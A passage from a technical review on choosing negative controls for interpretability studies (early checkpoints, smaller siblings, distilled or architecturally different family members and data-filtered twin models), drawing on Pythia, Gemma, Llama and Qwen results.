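Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found a larger spread in timing when they measured behaviour. For ten runs of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14M to 410M, they looked for the first checkpoint at which the model's most probable next token was the right answer to a test sentence. Larger models usually reached this point earlier, but runs of the same size could differ widely. All ten runs at 160M and at 410M eventually learned to repeat a string from earlier in the text, while some runs of the smaller models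 never did.

These findings are compatible with the similar token counts that Tigges et al. reported. Trott and Baherwani et al. both tested models only up to 410M parameters, which is about where Tigges et al. found that extra size stopped helping on indirect object identification. The checkpoints are also too sparse to resolve small differences in when heads form. Pythia has none between steps 512 and 1,000, so a head that forms after 1.2 billion tokens and one that forms after 2 billion first appear at the same checkpoint.

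The definition of success also matters. Baherwani and colleagues found that most seeds of models about the size of GPT-2 small failed at indirect object identification, although Tigges and colleagues counted the 160M model as having learned it. Making "Mary" more probable than "John" is much easier than making "Mary" more probable than every other token. A researcher testing whether a sibling lacks an ability can therefore get either result from the same model by changing the criterion.

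Baherwani and colleagues also compared the last checkpoint before a behaviour appeared with the first one after it, usually 1,000 steps later. Copying the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one closed most of the gap in the probability of the right answer. The two checkpoints share almost all their training, so few other differences could explain the result. But the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same sentence used to test them, which makes some improvement likely. In the 410M model, the overlap between the heads chosen for different sentences was nearly five times what chance would produce, so the selection wasn't simply noise.

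Token counts from Pythia don't apply to other model families. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked induction heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE. The heads had formed by 6.3 billion tokens in Pythia, but only by 23 billion in OLMo 1B. The first public OLMoE checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, already had them. A checkpoint at 8 billion tokens could therefore come after induction heads form in one family and before they form in another.

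The heads in the induction circuit also changed during training. Xu found that the early circuit contained about two-thirds of the final circuit's heads, but that only about a third of all the heads in either circuit were in both. For example, both proportions would hold if the early circuit had fifteen heads, the final circuit had nine, and they shared six, in which case nine early heads would have dropped out. Some of the heads that dropped out became attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token regardless of the text, and no longer contributed to induction. Others became duplicate-token heads and still mattered, although a search for induction heads would now miss them.

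Attention sinks can also distort comparisons that have nothing to do with induction. In OLMo 1B, the share of heads that act as sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between 117 and 264 billion tokens of training. If the control is a checkpoint from before the jump, most heads will attend differently in the target for a reason unrelated to the task.

### An early checkpoint that prefers the wrong answer

A checkpoint from before a model learns a task can perform well below chance, so it is not always a neutral baseline. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) scored Pythia models on indirect object identification by how often the right name had a higher logit than the repeated one, so guessing would give 50%. Accuracy began near 50%, fell far below it early in training and then rose almost to 100%.

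| Model | Step with the lowest accuracy | Accuracy at that step |
|---|---|---|
| 160M | 2,000 | 31.7% |
| 410M | 2,000 | 29.3% |
| 1B | 1,000 | 36.3% |

General language ability was not getting worse. In the 160M model, the average loss on a fixed sample of text fell steadily from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. The dip appeared in all nine additional runs of that model, with an average low of 27.7%, and it persisted with new names and sentence patterns.

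Dahiya and Blondin traced the dip to two processes that develop at different times. During the dip, some heads already copy the repeated name to the output, but the head that later does most to suppress that name is almost inactive. Replacing the copying heads' output in the 160M model with an average from sentences without a repeated name improved the logit difference by 0.80. The suppressing head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John" at step 2,000, 85% at step 3,000, and 93% at the end of training. Putting its final weights into the step-2,000 model raised the logit difference from −0.75 to 0.85, about a third of the way to its final value of 3.79. The timing fits the results of Tigges and colleagues, since step 2,000 corresponds to 4.2 billion tokens, when name-movers were forming.

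The same intervention can therefore have opposite effects at two checkpoints. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the 160M model's activations at the second "John" with activations from a sentence with a different name in that position. This raised the logit difference by 0.95 at step 2,000 and lowered it by 4.12 at the end of training. Random vectors of the same length had almost identical effects, so the result came from disrupting the original activation rather than from the new name. They also found reversals in other Pythia sizes, two GPT-2 models and OLMo-1B, though they don't claim that the models share one mechanism.

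A control with an effect in the opposite direction can mislead. Subtracting its logit difference from the target's gives 4.54, about 20% more than the target's own score. If only the absolute sizes of the effects are compared, the early checkpoint seems to contain a weaker version of the mature mechanism, although disrupting it helps performance. The 70M model is not a blank control for this task either. It never learned the task, according to Tigges and colleagues, but at its lowest point it improved when Dahiya and Blondin removed early information about the repetition.

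A circuit can get a high score on the standard faithfulness measure even when the model prefers the wrong name. Suppose the whole model has a logit difference of −0.75, the fully knocked-out model has 0, and a circuit has −0.60. By the usual formula, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.8, which would pass the threshold that Tigges and colleagues used. But the circuit would account for the model's preference for the wrong name. A researcher should therefore check the sign and size of the whole model's logit difference before interpreting any circuit from an early checkpoint.

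Finding similar circuits across examples doesn't show that a model can do the task, because the search can return much the same components for every example before the model has learned it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found circuits for individual examples of a task and measured how many components they shared. In OLMo-2-1B, this overlap peaked within the first 32 billion tokens of training, then declined. The model's accuracy was around chance for most of training, which made it hard to interpret how much the circuits mattered.

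### Tokens per parameter and late degradation

The finished Pythia models were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so the small models received many more tokens per parameter than the large ones.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Without the embedding tables |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 4,300 | 15,900 |
| 160M | 1,900 | 3,500 |
| 410M | 730 | 990 |
| 1.4B | 210 | 250 |
| 2.8B | 110 | 120 |
| 12B | 25 | 26 |

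*Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints on 50,000 tokens from the training corpus and found that it rose late in training in models with up to 410M parameters. The paper calls this saturation. Between its best checkpoint and the end of training, Pythia-160M's accuracy fell from 79.6% to 73.4% on science questions and from 40.3% to 38% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

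To judge how far the small models fell short, Godey and colleagues used a formula for the expected loss of a model with N parameters after T tokens:

L(N, T) = A / N^α + B / T^β + E.

Godey and colleagues fitted A = 119.09 and α = 0.246 to the Pythia models from 410M upwards and took the other constants from earlier work (B = 410.7, β = 0.28 and E = 1.69). The final checkpoints of the smaller models were on average 8% worse than the formula predicts, and their best checkpoints were about 4% worse. They expected some shortfall at the best checkpoints because the learning rate was still falling then.

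Godey and colleagues attribute saturation to the output layer. A model computes its logits by multiplying its final vector, which has d numbers (the model's width), by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, but the rank of this matrix can't exceed d, so the logits can vary in at most d independent ways across all contexts, even if correct prediction would require more. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck. To test its importance, Godey and colleagues froze several larger models and trained new output layers of limited rank. Performance became noticeably worse once the rank fell below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. The Pythia models up to 160M have widths of 768 or less.

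The internal signs of the problem appeared at about the same time as the rise in loss. In the models up to 160M, the final-layer vectors for different contexts suddenly began to point in similar directions, and a few directions began to dominate the output matrix. Sutter and colleagues suspected a similar bunching of activations in small trained models. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) argues that the bottleneck also harms training, because the output layer compresses the gradients that the rest of the network learns from.

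A narrow output layer is probably not the whole explanation. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained an OLMo-style 14M model that matched Pythia-14M except in how its layers were arranged. Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel on the same input, while the new model runs the MLP after attention. Pythia-14M got worse late in training, but the new model did not, even though its output layer was just as narrow.

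Kulkarni and colleagues also trained a version on only 8 billion tokens with small batches. A few directions dominated its output matrix much more strongly, but its loss didn't rise. This is weaker evidence than the matched pair because the much shorter run gave the model less time to degrade. The matched pair suggests that saturation depends on Pythia's design as well as on model size. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect the side-by-side arrangement but leave the cause open. Biderman and colleagues used that arrangement at every size for consistency, even though others advised against it below about 6 billion parameters.

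A null result in the final 70M or 160M checkpoint could mean that the model never formed the mechanism, that it formed it and lost it, or that its activations have become harder to analyse. Tigges and colleagues saw a possible example of such a loss in the 70M model, whose performance on subject–verb agreement declined at the end of training. Running the same analysis on the sibling's lowest-loss checkpoint can help distinguish these cases. If the mechanism is found there but not in the final checkpoint, the null result reflects late degradation and is weak evidence about the effect of scale.

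### Matching by tokens, compute or loss

Researchers can't match models of different sizes on every aspect of training. Pythia's 12B and 410M models were trained on the same number of tokens, but the 12B model used about 37 times as much compute, since training compute is roughly proportional to non-embedding parameters times tokens. Using an earlier checkpoint of the 12B model can equalize compute, but it introduces other differences, such as the number of tokens each model has seen.

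| What the researcher matches | Where to take the 12B model | What stays unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | At the end, after 300 billion tokens | Compute, loss, tokens per parameter |
| Compute | After 8 billion tokens, near step 4,000 | Text seen, progress through the learning-rate schedule |
| Loss | After about 4 to 6 billion tokens, near steps 2,000 to 2,700 | Text seen, learning-rate schedule, abilities that don't follow the average loss |

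The last row uses the formula fitted by Godey and colleagues, and the range depends on whether N includes the embedding tables. The estimate is rough because the formula doesn't account for an unfinished learning-rate schedule, so the real 12B model would probably reach that loss somewhat later.

Matching by tokens is the usual choice with Pythia because it takes no extra work. Both models were trained on the same text in the same order and completed their training schedules. This comparison suits claims about what a larger model learns from the same data. But the larger model is also better at predicting text in general, so a mechanism found only in the larger model may just accompany better prediction.

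Matching by compute or loss means using a large model that has barely begun training. At step 4,000, the 12B model's learning rate is still close to its peak of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, about four times the 410M model's final rate. A high learning rate keeps the weights moving, and some of the improvement that normally comes as the rate falls hasn't happened yet. Stopping the 410M model after 8 billion tokens, so that both models have seen 26 tokens per parameter, has the same drawback. If the sibling is the 70M model, matching compute means stopping the 12B model near step 240, before even induction heads have formed.

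Equal loss doesn't guarantee equal ability either. Dahiya and Blondin found that the 12B model chose the right name only 42% of the time at step 2,000, which is within the range where its loss is estimated to match the finished 410M model's. The finished 410M model almost always chooses the right name. A researcher who compared only these two checkpoints could conclude that the ability disappears with scale, when the larger model hasn't learned it yet.

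The cleanest way to avoid an unfinished learning-rate schedule is to train a separate model for each planned length, so that the learning rate falls fully every time. Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 small models this way, with budgets from 8 to 128 billion tokens, but few researchers could afford it for a 12B model. With published checkpoints, it's safer to analyze many checkpoints of both models and plot the results against tokens, compute and loss separately. If the larger model shows the mechanism only after its loss falls below the smaller model's final loss, better prediction remains a possible explanation. If the larger model shows it before reaching that loss, and the smaller model doesn't show it at any checkpoint, neither better prediction nor late degradation in the smaller model can easily explain the difference.

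## Differences in data, recipe and architecture within a family

Pythia is unusual in that models of every size were trained on the same text in the same order. Most developers want each model to perform as well as possible for its size, so they change the recipe from one size to the next. Two models in the same family can differ in how much text they were trained on, how their attention heads work, and whether one was distilled from the other.

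### What developers report about their families

The table below compares seven families, with token counts in trillions (T). The Pythia entries come from Biderman and colleagues, and those for the Allen Institute for AI's open models come from *Olmo 3* (2025). The Llama entries come from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and the model card *LLaMA 3.2 1B*. The Gemma entries come from Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) and *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), and the Qwen entries come from the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) and *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

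| Family | Pretraining tokens | Corpus | Do smaller models imitate a larger one? | Attention | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.3T at every size | The Pile (public) | No | Multi-head | None |
| Olmo 3 | 5.93T (7B), 5.5T (32B) | Public | No | Multi-head (7B), grouped query (32B) | Instruct and reasoning versions |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | About 15T (8B to 405B), up to 9T (1B, 3B) | Private mix | 1B and 3B, after pruning | Grouped query | Fine-tuning and preference training, with help from the 405B model |
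| Gemma 2 | 2T (2B), 8T (9B), 13T (27B) | Private, mostly English | 2B and 9B, but not 27B | Grouped query | Answers from a larger teacher, then reinforcement learning |
| Gemma 3 | 2T (1B), 4T (4B), 12T (12B), 14T (27B) | Private, with images | All sizes | Grouped query | Imitation of a large teacher, then reinforcement learning |
| Qwen2.5 | Up to 18T, no count per size | Private, partly written by Qwen2 models | Only through synthetic text | Grouped query | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning |
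| Qwen3 | 36T at every size | Private, partly written by Qwen2.5 models | In post-training, up to 14B | Grouped query | Full recipe for the largest models, imitation for the rest |

In Gemma 2, the 27B model was trained on 6.5 times as many tokens as the 2B model, so a fact missing from the smaller model may never have appeared in its training data. Gemma 3 has one fairly well-matched pair, the 12B and 27B models, which have similar token counts and the same image encoder. The 1B model is a much worse match for the 27B model because it was trained on a seventh as many tokens, has no image encoder and has a context window a quarter as long.

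Later releases aren't independent of earlier ones. The Qwen Team added trillions of tokens to Qwen3's corpus by using Qwen2.5 models to clean up text from scanned documents and to write textbooks, questions and code. Qwen3 was trained on twice as many tokens as Qwen2.5, in 119 languages instead of 29, and has an extra normalisation step in its attention layers. Any of these changes could explain a difference between the two releases, and a similarity could come from text that the older models wrote.

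In some families, the attention mechanism depends on model size. Each position normally has a key, which determines whether a head attends to it, and a separate value, which the head copies from. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the Gemma 4 models from 12B upwards reuse keys as values in the layers that attend to the whole text. The two smallest models keep keys and values separate, but share them between some layers. A researcher can therefore patch keys and values separately in the smallest models, but the same experiment has no clear counterpart in the whole-text layers of the larger ones.

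### Small models that imitate larger ones

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. In ordinary pretraining, the target at each position is the token that actually came next. In distillation, it is the teacher's probability for every possible next token. Google DeepMind trained the two smaller Gemma 2 models to minimise

−Σ_x P_T(x | context) log P_S(x | context),

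where x runs over the vocabulary, P_T is the teacher's probability and P_S the student's. This loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

Suppose the teacher in the running example gives "Mary" a probability of 0.70 and "John" 0.02. Its logit difference is the logarithm of 35, or about 3.6. Ordinary training would only push the student towards "Mary", whereas distillation also pushes it towards the teacher's logit difference, which researchers use to measure the circuit.

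A distilled student is a poor negative control because it was trained to imitate the kind of model it is compared with. It may even have acquired behaviours that its training text alone would not have produced. If an analysis gives a positive result in both models, the student's result isn't an independent replication, because the behaviour may have come from the teacher.

A null result is harder to interpret in a student distilled from its teacher's answers. If the student can't perform the task despite this training, limited capacity is a more plausible explanation than it would be for an ordinary small model. But this kind of distillation only constrains outputs, so a student that performs the task without the teacher's circuit may have found another way to produce the same answers. The missing circuit is therefore weak evidence about what the task requires.

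Distillation also makes the number of parameters a less reliable measure of scale. Google DeepMind trained a 2B model on 500 billion tokens, and its average score on three benchmarks was 60.3 when trained from scratch and 67.7 when trained with a 7B teacher. A distilled 400M model also reached the same perplexity (a measure of prediction error) as a 1B model trained from scratch. In the released Gemma 2 family, the 2B and 9B models are distilled but the 27B model isn't, so the 9B and 27B models differ in training objective as well as size.

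The smallest Llama models are even more closely related. According to Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024), Meta made the 1B and 3B models by removing parts of the Llama 3.1 8B network, then training what remained on the outputs of the 8B and 70B models. Some of the 1B model's attention heads may therefore descend directly from heads in the 8B model. If a researcher finds the same circuit in both, shared ancestry is the likely reason, so the result doesn't show that separately trained models would develop that circuit.

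In Qwen3, distillation comes after pretraining. The Qwen Team fine-tuned the models up to 14B on answers from larger models, then trained each student to match the logits of the 32B or 235B model on answers the student had generated. The post-trained 0.6B and 4B models, the two sizes in the Write comparison, therefore had the same kind of teacher, so they are better matched with each other than either is with the 32B model, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The base versions have not been distilled in this way, so they are the safer choice for comparing sizes.

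To measure how distillation affects circuits, researchers would need pairs of models that differ only in whether they were trained with a teacher. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) trained such pairs, mostly on 50 billion tokens, to compare their performance. It also found that a weak teacher can improve a stronger student, so the larger of two siblings may be the distilled one.

### Grouped query attention

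In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Grouped query attention gives each head its own queries but makes several heads share one set of keys and values. If a layer has h query heads and n sets of keys and values, query head i (counting from 0) uses set number

⌊i / r⌋, with r = h / n,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and two sets in each layer, so heads 0 to 5 share the first set and heads 6 to 11 share the second.

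Sharing keys and values between attention heads saves memory, because a model has to store them for all earlier tokens while it generates text. The specifications in *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) give 262,144 stored numbers per token for OLMo-2-7B, which has standard attention, and 28,672 for Qwen2.5-7B, which uses sharing.

The number of query heads that share one set of keys and values can vary within a family. In Qwen3, it is two in the 0.6B model, four in the 4B model and eight in the 32B model. Zeroing the values in one set therefore disables four times as many heads in the 32B model as in the 0.6B model.

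Researchers sometimes get a model's attention type wrong. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) uses Llama-3.2-1B as an example of multi-head attention and compares it with a Qwen2.5 model to study the effect of grouping. But Meta states that all Llama 3.2 models use grouped query attention, so both models in the comparison use it. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) also mislabels Llama 3.1 8B as multi-head. It lists Gemma-2-2B as multi-query, which would mean that all heads share one set of keys and values, but the model has four sets for its eight heads.

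### Circuits in Pythia and Qwen2.5

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that attention type predicts the shape of a circuit better than parameter count does. The study covers three Pythia models with multi-head attention and three Qwen2.5 models with grouped query attention. It tests indirect object identification, induction on random tokens, and recall of facts such as the capital of France. For each task, Venkatesh disabled heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to cause 80% of the possible damage.

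| Model | Indirect object | Induction | Facts known to all three models in the family | Facts known to this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 | 36 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The counts are lower for Qwen2.5 in every column, but the two families' counts use different units. Disabling one "head" in Qwen2.5 disabled a shared set of values and the six or seven query heads that use it. In the 1.5B model, the single ablation that broke indirect object identification removed six of 336 query heads (1.8%). In Pythia-1.4B, removing two of 384 heads (0.5%) was enough, so the Pythia circuit is more concentrated by this measure. The induction result is also uncertain, since six ablations in Qwen2.5-1.5B could have removed up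 to 36 query heads, compared with 22 in Pythia-1.4B. Only the difference in factual recall is clearly too large for the different units to explain, and even there Pythia-6.9B needed just four ablations on the facts it could itself recall.

Some of the Pythia results are odd even on their own. Venkatesh found no working induction circuit in the 160M model, although Baherwani and colleagues found that all ten of their runs at that size learned to repeat a string. The model did worse than uniform guessing on the test even though one head in layer 8 clearly attended to the right position, so the problem may lie in the test sequences. The 160M model's logit difference on indirect object identification was only 0.29, whereas Dahiya and Blondin measured 3.79 with other sentences. When the starting value is that small, a minor disturbance is enough to cause 80% damage.

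Venkatesh reports an abrupt change in factual recall between the 0.5B and 1.5B Qwen2.5 models and calls it a phase transition. Disabling all the attention heads in layer 0, the first layer, lowered accuracy by 36.4% in the 0.5B model, 97.2% in the 1.5B model and 92.8% in the 7B model. In the 0.5B model, the most important head was in layer 4. (The number of ablations needed to break recall in that model is eight in the text but one in the results table.) Three sizes are too few to distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one. Grouped-query attention can't be the cause, because all three models use it, but the 0.5B model also has fewer layers than the other two and heads half as wide.

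The first layer of the larger models may not be specific to factual recall. In the 1.5B model, the top five heads for indirect object identification were heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, and the top head for factual recall was head 6 of the same layer. These heads all belong to one group, which shares a single set of keys and values. In layer 0 of the 7B model, the top heads were 1 to 5 for indirect object identification and 0 for factual recall, and these also belong to one group. A group that is indispensable for two such different tasks may perform a function necessary for processing any text. Venkatesh found that disabling a random head in a middle layer did no damage, but that control doesn't test whether the layer 0 group has such a general function. Measuring the loss on ordinary text after disabling the group would test this.

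The study can't attribute any difference between Pythia and Qwen2.5 to grouped query attention, because the two families differ in other ways too. Venkatesh acknowledges differences in data, tokenizer and training recipe, but still considers grouping the simplest explanation. *Scalar Smoothness Is One Point on a Besov Spectrum* (2026) adds differences in the MLPs, the normalisation and the arrangement of the layers. Qwen2.5 was also trained on up to 60 times as many tokens as Pythia, and Venkatesh tested its factual knowledge with a question-and-answer format but had Pythia complete plain sentences. For a claim about attention types, the six models amount to one comparison between two families.

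OLMo-2-7B would be an easy further test, because it combines standard multi-head attention with a recent, much longer training run. Circuits as diffuse as Pythia's would support the explanation by attention type, while circuits as concentrated as those of Qwen2.5 would make data or training the more likely cause. The comparison would be imperfect because OLMo 2 also places its normalisation differently from Pythia, as *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) notes.

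The best test would use two models that differ only in grouping. Google DeepMind trained such a pair of 9B models while developing Gemma 2, one with multi-head attention and the other with grouped-query attention. The multi-head model averaged 50.3 on four benchmarks, and the grouped-query model averaged 50.8. Their circuits could still differ despite the similar scores, so running the ablations from *Architecture, Not Scale* on this pair would be informative.

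### Outlier features and the 6.7-billion threshold

Research on outlier features shows how a training choice can look like an effect of scale. An outlier feature is a dimension of the residual stream whose values are far larger than the rest. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers et al., 2022) counted a dimension as an outlier if its magnitude exceeded 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and for at least 6% of tokens. It found that outliers suddenly spread to all layers at about 6.7 billion parameters.

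Outlier dimensions matter for quantization, which saves memory by storing numbers in fewer bits. An 8-bit integer format has about 127 steps on each side of zero. If the largest value in a vector is 3, each step is 0.024, and most other values have small rounding errors. If one dimension reaches 60, each step is 0.47, and every value with magnitude below about 0.24 becomes zero. Dettmers and colleagues found that simple quantization began to fail at the same model size at which the outliers spread.

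Ahmadian and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* that outlier dimensions depend on training conditions and don't inevitably come with size. A comparison between siblings on either side of 6.7 billion parameters would have supported the conclusion that scale produces outliers. Ahmadian and colleagues varied the training settings at a fixed size of 6 billion parameters, and also trained a series of models from 410 million to 52 billion. None of these models had an outlier dimension by the definition of Dettmers and colleagues. They also lowered the threshold from 6 to 4.2, the lowest value that left one outlier in the 410M model, and most of the 6B variants still had none.

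Later work has mostly looked for causes in the training process and the design of the layers. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training*, He et al. (2024) trained a 7B model with a standard layer design on only 6 billion tokens, and extreme outliers appeared. They treat the optimiser and the layer design as ways to control these outliers. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) attributes the growth of such values to weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) discusses evidence that normalisation layers encourage them. The causes remain in dispute, but comparison with a smaller model from the same family wouldn't have revealed weight decay or normalisation as a candidate.

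Outliers can also distort comparisons unrelated to quantization. CKA adds up squared values, so a few dimensions with huge values can dominate the score. If the target has these outliers and the sibling doesn't, the two models may look dissimilar even when most of their other dimensions agree.

### Twins trained on different data

A model of the same size trained without the relevant data avoids many of these problems. Like an untrained copy, it matches the target's width and depth, but it is also fully trained, so it can expose artifacts that depend on training. We know why it should lack the effect, because the training text that produces the effect was deliberately removed.

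*Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained 6.9B models that can serve as negative controls, although its aim was safety. Some were trained from scratch on the full corpus and others on a version without text related to biological threats. The filtered models lacked much of this knowledge but did as well as the others on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens meant to teach it to them. This suggests the knowledge was absent, since a model that had only learned to suppress it would probably have recovered it sooner.

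A researcher who claims that a probe detects knowledge of pathogens could run it on both the filtered and unfiltered twins. If the probe does equally well on the filtered twin, it is probably detecting something else, such as the vocabulary of the questions. If it fails on the filtered twin, a second probe for knowledge that was not filtered out, such as astronomy, can show that probing works in that model.

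The main cost of training a matched control is another training run. According to Meta, the 1B model of Llama 3.2 took 370,000 H100 GPU-hours, or $740,000 at two dollars an hour. Retraining only the last part of a run is much cheaper. To study gender bias in Pythia, Biderman and colleagues changed most masculine pronouns to feminine ones in the last 7% or 21% of training. The shorter version needs about 21 billion tokens instead of 300 billion, and it reduced bias on the benchmark they targeted. Late retraining can show that data influences a behaviour, but it can't provide a model in which the behaviour never formed, because the model has already seen most of its normal training text.

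Changing the data can also introduce unintended differences. The deduplicated Pile has only 207 billion tokens, so the Pythia models were trained on it for about one and a half passes. After roughly step 98,700, training repeated documents, which works against deduplication. Biderman and colleagues suggest comparing checkpoints just before and just after that point. Filtering has a similar problem, because the developer has to replace the removed text or accept a shorter run. A filter for dangerous biology will also remove some harmless biology and miss some dangerous material.

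Training a twin model on filtered data works best as a control for specific knowledge. It isn't practical for indirect object identification, which would require removing every sentence that mentions two people, or for induction, which would require removing all repetition. A model that lacks the filtered knowledge may also still have the mechanisms for using it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, and they presumably recall other facts in the same way as their unfiltered twins.

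A same-size twin also isn't enough to test a claim about scale. That takes at least four models, a large and a small one trained with the relevant data and a large and a small one trained without it. Suppose a probe scores 0.85 on the large model trained with the data and 0.60 on the large model trained without it, and the small models score 0.70 and 0.58. The data then adds 0.25 in the large model and 0.12 in the small one, and only the difference of 0.13 is evidence that the larger model gained more from the same text.

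*DataDecide* (2025) applies this kind of design on a much larger scale. It trains models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora, and includes more than 30,000 checkpoints. It was built to predict which corpus will produce the best large model, but researchers could also use it to check whether a mechanism appears at the same size on every corpus. If the mechanism appeared at 300 million parameters on one corpus and never on another, size alone couldn't be the explanation. But the suite stops at 1 billion parameters, so researchers can't use it to settle claims such as the one about the Write circuit, which Mao and colleagues first found at 4 billion. Its corpora also differ in many ways at once, so finding out which difference matters would still require a twin trained with only that part of the data removed.

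## Deciding whether two models share a circuit

Matching the data and training recipe doesn't help if the researcher hasn't decided what would count as finding the same circuit in both models. If head 2 in layer 5 is an induction head in the target but not in the sibling, the sibling may still have induction heads elsewhere. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two heads along with their weights leaves the model's output unchanged. Even when two training runs use the same architecture and data, there is no reason to expect a function to appear in the same position in both models.

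### Five ways for circuits to correspond

Trott distinguishes five ways in which a finding about one model might hold in another. Applied to induction heads, they give five different claims.

| Correspondence | What the two models would have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | Both have heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it |
| Positional | The heads are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |
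| Developmental | The heads form after a similar number of training tokens |
| Relational | The heads read from previous-token heads in an earlier layer |
| Configurational | The heads' weights occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights |

Trott treats function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same. The other four criteria aren't required, but each one that holds makes the match more convincing. One can also hold without another, as happened with timing and position for his 1-back heads. He considers the objection that automated circuit discovery makes these criteria unnecessary, since researchers could analyse every new model from scratch. He answers that they would still need terms for describing how the resulting circuits agree and differ.

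The choice of level matters even more when claiming that a sibling lacks a circuit. It's easy to show that the sibling has no matching head at one particular position, but this is almost no evidence that it lacks the mechanism. Showing that nothing in the sibling performs the same function is much more informative, but it's harder because the researcher has to rule out every head, and every combination of heads, that could do so.

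Two models can perform the same function with different algorithms. To check whether a list of ten integers from 1 to 10 contains each number exactly once, a network could sort the list and compare it with 1 to 10, or look for duplicates. If the target sorts and the sibling looks for duplicates, the sibling has the ability but lacks the target's mechanism.

### Testing for a shared algorithm without naming it

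Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test for whether two models use the same algorithm that doesn't require anyone to describe the algorithm. They start from the principle that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. In practice, the test works as follows:

1. Make variants of each model by disturbing only components outside its circuit for the task. Each variant should still use the original algorithm.
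2. Run the variants on the same inputs and measure how well a linear map converts one variant's activations into another's, in both directions.
3. Score a point if a variant of model A is at least as close to another variant of A as to a variant of B. Do the same starting from B.
4. Repeat this n times, add up the points to get s, and compute

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If both models always resemble their own variants more than each other, s is 2n and the congruity is 0. If they do so only half the time, s is n and the congruity is 1. With ten rounds and 13 points, the congruity is 0.7.

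Sun and Toneva first tried the test on the list-checking task, where they knew the right answer. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

Sun and Toneva then applied the test to indirect object identification in two GPT-2 models and several Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. This fits earlier studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 and a different one across the Pythia sizes. Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B counted as equivalent, so Sun and Toneva suggest that interpreting the smaller model would have been enough for this task.

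The grouping by family is weaker evidence about algorithms than it appears. GPT-2 and Pythia learned from different text with different tokenizers, which could make their activations hard to map onto each other whatever algorithm they use. In the same paper, Sun and Toneva also found more congruity between two different tasks in one model than between one task in two families. The congruity between GPT-2 predicting ordinary text and GPT-2 naming parts of speech was 0.48. The agreement between Pythia sizes is more informative, though those models also share their training text.

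The test's main limitation for negative controls is that it disturbs everything outside the circuit, so it requires first finding a circuit in each model. If circuit discovery finds nothing in the sibling, the test can't be run. It can therefore support a claim that two models share an algorithm, but not a claim that one of them has none.

### How much attention heads differ between seeds

Before attributing a difference between siblings to size, a researcher needs to know how much two runs of the same model differ. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured this in 26 small architectures. Twenty-four of them combine 2, 4 or 8 layers with 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLPs, and with one of two optimisers. They trained each of these 50 times with different seeds. They trained the other two, which use the GPT-2 small design with one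 optimiser each, five times each.

Their stability score compares where heads attend. For each prompt, a head produces a table with a row for every token, showing how the head divides its attention between that token and the earlier ones. The score for one head takes four steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the head's table and the table of a head in the same layer of another run.
2. Average this similarity over the prompts.
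3. Repeat for every head in that layer of the other run, and keep the highest average.
4. Average these best matches over all the other runs.

For head i in a set of N runs, this gives

S_i = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ_n max_j s(i, j, n),

where s(i, j, n) is the average similarity between head i and head j of run n. Because the score searches for the best match, the arbitrary order of heads within a layer has no effect on it.

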